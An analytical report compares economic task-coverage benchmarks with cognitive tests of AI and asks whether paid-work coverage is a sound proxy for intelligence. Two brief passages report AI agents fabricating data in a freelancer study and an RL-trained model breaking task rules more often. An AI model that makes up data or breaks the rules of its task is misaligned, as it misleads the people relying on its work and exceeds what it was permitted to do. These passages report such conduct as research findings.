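The simplest remedy for moving prices is to fix the tasks, quantities and wages at a stated date, as Karnofsky did in part by defining transformative AI in terms of the jobs of 2016. This removes the circularity, but the basket goes out of date as new work appears, so evaluators would have to replace it every few years. If they scored the same systems on the old and new baskets at each change, readers could separate progress in AI from changes in the economy.

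Another remedy is to weight tasks by hours instead of wages. The office system's coverage is then 50%, and unions, licensing rules and price cuts can't change it. An hour of a cleaner's work also counts the same as an hour of a lawyer's, which suits a measure of how much of people's work AI can do.

Hours can change too. If people stop doing the three office tasks because the system does them, the 50 hours of human work that remain are all nursing and cleaning, and the system's coverage of current human work is zero. So an evaluator who weights tasks by hours still has to choose a base date.

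A third approach is to price what the system produces. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. They ran open-weight models on GDPval's 220 public tasks and had an AI grader compare the results with experts' work. They credited a model with the task's full price for a win or tie and nothing for a loss, then subtracted the cost of running the model. The most productive model, GLM 5.2, earned an average of $74.19 per task and cost $1.92 to run.

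Counting the expert hours saved instead of dollars changed the order of some occupations. Factory supervision produced about 20% less net value per joule than protective work, such as writing up retail investigations, but saved 23% more time per joule. The dollar ranking favours well-paid fields. Computing produced nearly four times as much net value per joule as personal services, such as planning trips, even though the model succeeded at fewer computing tasks for the same energy.

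Joules-to-GDP uses GDPval's formula of expert hours times the median wage, so despite its name, it measures something closer to the cost of producing the work than to the price of the output. The formula gives the same value to a report that saves a company from bankruptcy and one that nobody reads if they took the same time to write. Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not measured GDP and suggest checking them against independent experts' valuations.

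One of their experiments also shows the circularity outside a made-up economy. They compared the same GLM 5.2 deliverables with work by experts who had used AI. These experts needed about 23% less time, which lowered the price of the tasks, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work about half as often. Its net value per joule fell by 70%. Much of the drop fairly reflects a higher standard, but the part that comes from the experts' shorter hours is purely a change in price.

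Asking buyers what they would pay for each deliverable would get closer to the value of the output. This would solve the problem of the unread report, but not that of moving prices. Once an AI system can draft a lease for two dollars, few buyers will offer $800 for one, however much they need it. So buyers' valuations would need a base date as much as wages do.

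## Whether economic and cognitive scores agree

Cognitive tests avoid the problem of shifting prices, since a model's score on a memory test doesn't change when lawyers' fees fall. If cognitive and economic scores agreed, evaluators could use whichever was cheaper or more stable. The results so far suggest that the two kinds of score rank models in a fairly similar order but agree very little on how close AI is to human ability.

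### A battery of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate in people. The paper's test battery gives each of ten abilities up to 10 points.

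| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability consists of narrower ones with their own tests. For example, a model earns the two points for common sense only if it scores above 85% on a test of physical intuition and above 80% on a test of everyday morality. It gets no partial credit and can't use a search engine.

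GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it could not keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can hide such gaps, since a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia because it has no long-term memory. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

The total also depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 90% if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, and 35% if only working memory, memory storage, vision and hearing did. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article cites a method that penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to roughly 24%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, but that people chose the test adaptations, weights and pass mark for AI.

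### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of intelligence, the ability to learn something new. The model plays abstract, turn-based games without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal is and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

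ARC Prize runs the test in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses features from the model's developer that preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup at its highest reasoning setting.

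In a third setup, Astra could also write and run code, and it built small programs to solve the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players did not have those tools.

The programs would be valid answers on an economic benchmark, because economic tests specify the product and mostly leave the method open. Cognitive tests control what the test-taker can rely on, such as tools or prior knowledge, and their answers don't have to be useful to anyone.

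| | Ability battery | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it samples | Ten broad mental abilities | Unfamiliar games | Freelance projects |
| Human comparison | A well-educated adult | The median player who finished the level | The professional who did the project |
| What it holds fixed | The ability each question tests | The lack of instructions | The client's brief and files |

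### Scores for the same models

GPT-5 scored 57% on the cognitive battery, about 34 times its score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Newer models also do much better on ARC-AGI-3 than on most tests of paid work.

| Model | Cognitive score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% on the battery | 39.0% on GDPval, 1.7% on the RLI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, or 99.9% adapted | 20.8% on the RLI, 65% of Epoch AI's criteria |
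| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, or 100% adapted | Below Epoch AI's employee standard |
| Fable 5.2 | 79% on ARC-AGI-3 | 41.3% on the RLI, below Epoch AI's employee standard |

According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users were reporting faults. ARC Prize gives the model's standard score as 70.3%, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

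GPT-5's scores on the cognitive battery and GDPval are fairly close, and both are far above its RLI score, so the gap isn't simply between cognitive and economic tests.

### Whether the tests rank models alike

Few studies have published correlations between economic benchmarks and general measures of ability. Wan and colleagues found that general benchmarks predict GDPval scores to some extent, though usually no better than their own questions about work do.

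A few recent models allow a rough check. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index in October 2026, with Fable 5.1 just below them at 166. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the lead.

The four models with published RLI scores rank in the same order on the RLI as on the index. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about 21%, and Fable 5.1 17.9%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four models would match the index one time in 12, and only seven of the 240 projects separate GPT-6 Astra from Fable 5.1.

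Older RLI scores are even less useful for this purpose because one lucky project could have changed the order. Manus completed six projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five (a score of 2.1%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*), and GPT-5 completed four.

### Agreement that comes from progress over time

A high correlation across many models can also be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones generally know more words, but only because both height and vocabulary increase with age. The same can happen with AI models, as in these made-up scores:

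| Model | Year | Cognitive score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 6 |
| B | 2024 | 25 | 4 |
| C | 2025 | 45 | 16 |
| D | 2025 | 50 | 14 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 31 |
| F | 2026 | 75 | 29 |

The rank correlation between economic and cognitive scores across all six models is 0.83. Within each year, however, the model with the higher cognitive score has the lower economic score, so an employer choosing between models E and F would do better to ignore the cognitive test.

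Shared causes like this are likely in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in their initial training. Using more computing may improve both a model's reasoning and its work on spreadsheets, even if neither improvement causes the other.

Comparing models from the same month removes most of this effect. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both came out in early September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's index of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra also did slightly better on the RLI, and the two tied on Epoch AI's own work.

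But Astra's lead on the index depends on which benchmarks count. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. The overall gap was also small compared with ordinary score revisions, since Fable 5.1's score had risen to 166 by October.

The two kinds of score disagree more clearly for the best models from November. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, by 79% to 70.3%. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, the SemiAnalysis benchmark of high-value work, despite doing badly at software engineering. Two pairs of models are too few to settle the question. A proper test would need many models, with each score measured against the average for models of the same age.

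### General indices that contain paid work

Some correlations are high partly because the economic and cognitive measures overlap. Despite its name, the Intelligence Index gives a quarter of its weight to knowledge work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, including producing files for office projects, automating tasks in business software and answering questions about long documents. Another quarter is coding, which is also paid work.

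This overlap alone could make the index correlate with its knowledge-work part. If models' knowledge-work scores varied as much as their average score on the rest of the index, and the two were unrelated, that correlation would still be 0.32. If coding also counted as economic, and the two halves of the index varied equally and were unrelated, the correlation between the index and its economic half would be 0.71.

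GDPval-AA is not part of the index, so its correlation with the index would be inflated only to the extent that it resembles the tests the index includes. Researchers would have to remove tests of useful work from the index before using it to find out whether reasoning ability predicts useful work.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The human baseline is a different score on each test, so 57% on one and 1.7% on another would not mean that AI is 57% or 1.7% of the way to human ability, even if both tests ranked every model identically. On the RLI, the professional's work sets the pass standard, so it would score 100% by definition. On GDPval, a second expert as good as the first would score just over 50% if ties count as successes. On the battery, 100% represents someone who has mastered everything it tests, which many well-educated adults have not.

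A well-educated adult would presumably do well on most of the battery but would probably fail nearly all RLI projects in architecture, animation, audio and game development. A very low RLI score is therefore compatible with human-level general intelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. They say that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation.

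The designers also chose difficulty differently. ARC Prize uses games that people can solve because it aims to measure what people can do and AI still can't, and it creates harder tests as AI catches up. The RLI left out writing projects partly because AI could already do many of them. Both choices initially kept scores low, and neither produces a random sample of what people can do.

A single model's score on one test can also vary widely. In ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its reasoning setting. The adapted setup is the fairer comparison with the RLI, where agents also have software that helps them work, but using it widens the gap to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against 20.8% on the RLI.

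AI also appears to improve much faster on one test than on the other. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored more than 60 times as much in the standard setup. Its RLI score was only five times the best result from before July, which was Claude Opus 4.6's 4.17%, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI-3 would think that AI had gone from almost nothing to human level in half a year, while the RLI shows rapid progress with most of the work still to do.

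### What cognitive tests miss

Marcus (2026), a co-author of the battery paper, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day of the launch that the model's success on ARC-AGI was impressive but no proof of AGI. He expected it to struggle often with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers can be checked.

In October, Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI found, largely as expected, that models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgement. Models also had trouble learning patterns, such as Epoch AI's graphic style, from examples. This is surprising if ARC-AGI-3 measures a general ability to discover rules. One possible explanation is that its games have fixed rules and signal when a level is complete, whereas a model gets no such feedback when its chart is too cluttered.

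ARC Prize itself says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A high score therefore can't replace a test of finished work, and a developer's description of its own model can't either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as "a new standard for professional work", but GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

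### What economic tests miss

Each GDPval task comes with all the files the model needs, so the benchmark could not have detected the weakness behind GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories. An employer who relied on the GDPval score might discover only later that they had to tell the model the same preferences every week.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, developers often give a model a very long document to read each time because it doesn't retain the contents. This can be enough for a high economic score, but it becomes expensive and unreliable when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

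Economic tests also provide little evidence of how well a model would handle unfamiliar work. Suppose one system drafts leases well because it was trained on millions of them, and another because it can learn the job from a manual. They would get the same score until a change in the law gave them new rules to learn. A test like ARC-AGI-3 distinguishes them better because it gives both systems something new to learn.

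Economic scores seldom explain why a model failed. GPT-5 may have done badly on the RLI's design projects because it couldn't use the software, plan the work or see what was wrong with the result. Its score of zero for visual reasoning on the cognitive battery makes the last explanation plausible. Researchers could test this by checking whether models with better visual scores complete more of the design projects than other models released at about the same time.

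## Whether the value of labour is a sound proxy for intelligence

A system's economic coverage is not the same thing as its intelligence, but evaluators could still treat one as a sign of the other. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Paid work is varied.
2. Doing such varied work takes general ability, because nobody could prepare a machine separately for every task.
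3. People pay for results that matter to them, so the tasks aren't arbitrary, as the puzzles in a test can be.
4. A system that can do most paid work is therefore generally intelligent.

A person who could do most of the jobs in the economy would certainly be intelligent. For a machine, each premise needs more support.

### How varied work is for a machine

Many of O*NET's 18,796 tasks may depend on the same few skills. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) labels the skills behind 2,131 computer-based tasks in 287 occupations, and estimates that five skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) account for 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. On that estimate, a system good at only those five skills could do most digital work.

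The figure is less striking than it sounds. The researchers concentrated on skills that seemed feasible to automate, and the 2,131 tasks are only 11% of O*NET's total. The skills are also very broad. "Writing" includes both a letter of condolence and a patent application, and someone who writes one well may write the other badly.

The way AI agents did the work is better evidence that digital tasks are alike. The same researchers gave 16 tasks to 48 freelancers and several agents. The agents wrote programs for essentially all of them, even visual tasks such as designing a logo, which people mostly did by eye with graphical tools. So tasks that people do in quite different ways can all be programming tasks for a machine. Programming did not work equally well for every task, though. The 2025 agents in the study often produced worse work than the freelancers and sometimes made up data.

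Benchmarks reduce the variety further. Of the 502 reference files in JobBench, 405 are PDFs, Excel spreadsheets or plain data tables, so a system that handles these formats well has an advantage in nearly every occupation JobBench tests. In their 2026 study of 43 benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that human work draws on a fairly even mix of gathering information, thinking, dealing with people and producing things. Yet 27% of the benchmark tasks needed only one skill, and about a third needed four or more.

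The economy is therefore varied enough to support the argument, but most coverage scores are based on tasks that are too similar to one another. A system that could teach a class, settle a dispute and close a company's accounts would show much more generality than one that produced good documents for 44 occupations.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The best-known objection to the second premise comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence, which it defines as how efficiently a system acquires skills. By this definition, if two systems become equally good at the same range of unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

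On this view, a developer can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. Chollet's extreme example is a table that stores a good move for a huge number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one in the table. With enough entries, it could play any given game well, but the table for one game would not help it play another.

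A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years on the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Machines' skills easily mislead people because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess or keep accounts, so someone who does either well must have learned it, using an ability they could have used to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet concludes that a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

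He does not object to measuring skill when the only goal is to get the task done, as it often is for employers. ARC Prize similarly calls automating most economically valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

Chollet's definition has critics too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all of intelligence. An elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still be exceptionally good at deciding hard cases, and it would be odd for a definition of intelligence to ignore that ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. That is a fair criticism of the puzzles, but not of the distinction between skill and learning efficiency, because an evaluator could instead measure how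 efficiently a system learns a job.

### What developers buy

By 2025, developers were paying on a large scale to prepare systems for particular kinds of work. Under the second premise, doing this for each kind of work would be too expensive, and Chollet's point would matter little. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. This requires a large supply of tasks with reliable graders.

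For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that sell such tasks. Mathematics and coding came first, but demand was growing quickly for office work such as filing expense reports and making spreadsheets. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. One founder said laboratories look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and evaluators choose tasks for economic benchmarks in much the same way.

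The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At $2,000 per training task, $1 billion would buy 500,000, or about 27 for every task in O*NET. The real purchases would be much less evenly spread, and some of the money would go on simulated software. But a large developer seems able to afford to prepare a model separately for most kinds of digital work.

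Developers also pay experts to find work that models can't yet do. Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* describes an expert who could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but found this harder with GPT-5. That could mean GPT-5 was better at learning, or that earlier experts had already closed the obvious gaps.

Some of the companies that sell training tasks also help to write the tests. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* advertises that the top five AI laboratories use the company, which also runs the APEX benchmarks. Kan and colleagues credit startups that build training environments with much of the recent improvement on specialist benchmarks, and they made GDPx with such companies. This does not show that test questions have leaked into training, but if the same kinds of experts write both sets of tasks to similar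 specifications, a model may do better on the test than on work for an ordinary client.

### What training on work does to scores

Several experiments by Surge AI, which sells training tasks, show how much this practice raises scores and how far the gains spread. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional computer-parts shop. Its pass rate on 150 other tasks at the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, a gain larger than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. At the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews, 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, excluding computing.

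The model also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use and customer service, so it had learned more than the details of one shop.

Mehta and Chen (2026) provide more detail in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They trained separate copies of one NVIDIA model on five sets of tasks and tested each copy on related work. The table shows some of the results.

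| Training tasks | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about PDFs | GDP.pdf, on professional documents | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| Office software | AutomationBench, on business software | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Programming | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| Reading charts | Chartography, with software tools | 39.4% | 50.6% |
| Reading charts | Chartography, without tools | 15.9% | 16.1% |
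| Questions about PDFs | AutomationBench | 13.5% | 21.5% |

Some of the gains were surprisingly narrow. Training on programming raised scores on one programming test but made no clear difference on a similar one. Training on charts helped a great deal when the model had the tools it had practised with, but hardly at all without them. A person who improved that much at reading charts would presumably keep some of the improvement without the tools.

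Across the 12 main tests, gains also averaged higher on the four that Surge AI built (11.5 points) than on the eight that others built (7.0). The tests differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the gap. Mehta and Chen removed training documents and charts that matched those in the company's benchmarks.

The last row is the best evidence for the other side. The copy trained on PDFs improved by eight points on business software, which it had never been trained on. When asked to convert invoices into dollars at the latest exchange rates, the original model used rates from memory, while the PDF-trained copy searched the company's files and found the right ones in a spreadsheet. It had apparently learned to look things up, which is useful in almost any job. But it also broke the tasks' rules more often (in 40% of tasks, up from 34.7%), whereas the copy trained on office software broke them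 less often.

Training on one kind of work can also improve a model's performance on another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved programming, and its score on a programming test rose by 5.8 points. They think the model got better at keeping track of its goals and checking its work, but they call the causal link to the structure of the tasks a hypothesis. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports gains on five outside tests after similar training and notes that rewarding effort could explain some of them.

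Surge AI benefits if customers believe that its tasks teach general skills, so the narrow results are probably more trustworthy. The experiments don't support the idea that coverage is only memorisation, but they suggest that a model improves most on the kinds of work its developer paid for. A coverage score will therefore tend to overstate how well the model would do in a job that nobody prepared it for.

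### Calculators, children and unemployed scientists

The third premise, that people pay for results that matter to them, is true, but they pay for those results however they are produced. Clerks once earned wages for adding up columns of figures, and the pocket calculator took over much of that work without being intelligent in any general sense.

The calculator example shows that the value of a task is no evidence of the intelligence of the machine that does it. It doesn't refute the whole argument, because a calculator can do only a tiny share of paid work. If coverage is a sign of intelligence at all, it is because the work is broad, and weighting tasks by wages can hide how broad it is.

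Suppose an economy has ten tasks. A calculator can do one, which accounts for 30% of wages, and an apprentice can do five others, which together account for 20%. The calculator scores higher if tasks are weighted by wages (30% to 20%), but the apprentice scores higher if tasks are simply counted (50% to 10%). The count is clearly the better guide to which is more general, although it has the faults described in the first section.

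A capable ten-year-old can learn a new game in an afternoon or pick up a language after moving abroad, but can't draft a contract or nurse a patient to a professional standard, so the child's coverage of economic tasks is close to zero. Low coverage therefore doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence, even if high coverage would prove its presence. An AI system that scored badly on every economic benchmark might still learn faster than one that scored well.

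An unemployed scientist earns nothing but could do a scientist's job tomorrow. Coverage handles this case correctly because it measures the work someone can do, not the work they are paid for. The case is a problem only for measures based on earnings or on actual replacement of workers, such as the definition of transformative AI that requires machines to have replaced half of human work.

The case is more awkward if the scientist is unemployed because nobody will fund the subject. If an AI system solved a famous problem in a field with no paid jobs, its coverage would not change. Wages reflect what matters to people who can pay, and are a poor measure of how much thought the work requires.

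### Intelligence and job performance in people

Part of the proxy's appeal is the belief that intelligent people do better at work. They do on average, but the relationship is weaker than psychologists used to think. Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 paper estimated a correlation of 0.51 between general cognitive ability and job performance, and a 2022 reanalysis of twentieth-century data lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) found a correlation of only 0.22 in data from this century.

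Critics of the lower figures argue that they don't fully correct for employers already rejecting weak applicants, which makes ability look less important among the people hired. They also want the analysis to account for job complexity. The true figure may therefore be higher than 0.22.

Even so, job performance is a poor guide to one person's intelligence. If performance and IQ have a correlation of 0.22, a worker who does better than 84% of colleagues has an expected IQ only about 3 points above the colleagues' average. With a correlation of 0.51, the difference is about 8 points. Both figures assume that IQ varies as much among the colleagues as in the whole population.

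Job performance depends on more than cognitive ability. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), reports that structured interviews may predict performance better than cognitive tests. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) separately examines five measures of performance: supervisors' ratings, production records, work samples, instructors' ratings and grades. Pay is not among them, and it should be an even less reliable sign of ability because so much else affects it.

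There are good reasons not to apply these findings to machines. In people, mental abilities tend to go together, so someone with a large vocabulary is usually above average with numbers too. *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* (Kell and Lang, 2017) describes a common finding that once researchers know a person's general ability, measuring specific abilities adds little to their predictions. Measuring specific abilities could add a great deal for an AI model. GPT-5, for example, had full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories on the cognitive battery in the previous section, a combination that would be extraordinary in a working adult.

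People also have limited time to practise. An accountant who has mastered a new tax code has probably seen only a few hundred cases, which is why mastering it is a sign of ability. Developers can give a model as many cases as they can afford.

### What can be said for the proxy

The best reply to Chollet is that we know intelligence mainly by what it achieves. He himself quotes the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's summary of about 70 definitions, in which intelligence is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Paid work involves a wide range of both. If a system can do almost any job, its need for a lot of training seems a weak objection to calling it intelligent, since surgeons need a lot of training too.

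But medical school also prepares surgeons for patients unlike any they have seen. Chollet reads Legg and Hutter's summary as implying that the environments an agent faces may not be known in advance. On that reading, task coverage is evidence of intelligence only if at least some of the work is new to the system.

Evaluators can test whether a system's task coverage reflects general ability by holding tasks back. Keeping projects private, as the Remote Labor Index does, doesn't stop developers from buying thousands of similar ones to train on. Holding back a whole occupation would be a much stronger test. If a system covered 80% of the tasks in occupations its developer had trained it for and 50% in comparable occupations it hadn't been trained for, the 50% would be the better guide to how general it is. But outsiders rarely know what training data a developer has bought, so it is hard for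 them to tell which occupations were held back.

Evaluators could also measure learning directly. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) places an AI agent as a trainee in 50 simulated workplace scenarios, each with two to six tasks. It tracks success day by day to see whether the agent learns from experience, and compares what the agent discovers alone with what it can do under human guidance. A test like this combines Chollet's question with realistic work, and would give more credit for the ability to learn than for fixed skill.

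For many decisions, it matters little whether the value of labour is a sound proxy for intelligence. A government preparing for unemployment among bookkeepers needs to know whether AI can keep books, and the effect on bookkeepers is the same however the system learned to do it. Task coverage measures that ability more directly than any test of reasoning.

What happens to the bookkeepers next depends more on how the system learns. If AI has to practise each new kind of work separately, people have a head start in new jobs until a developer thinks the work is worth the cost of training. If AI can learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person can, they may have no head start. Two systems with the same coverage today could therefore leave displaced workers with very different prospects.
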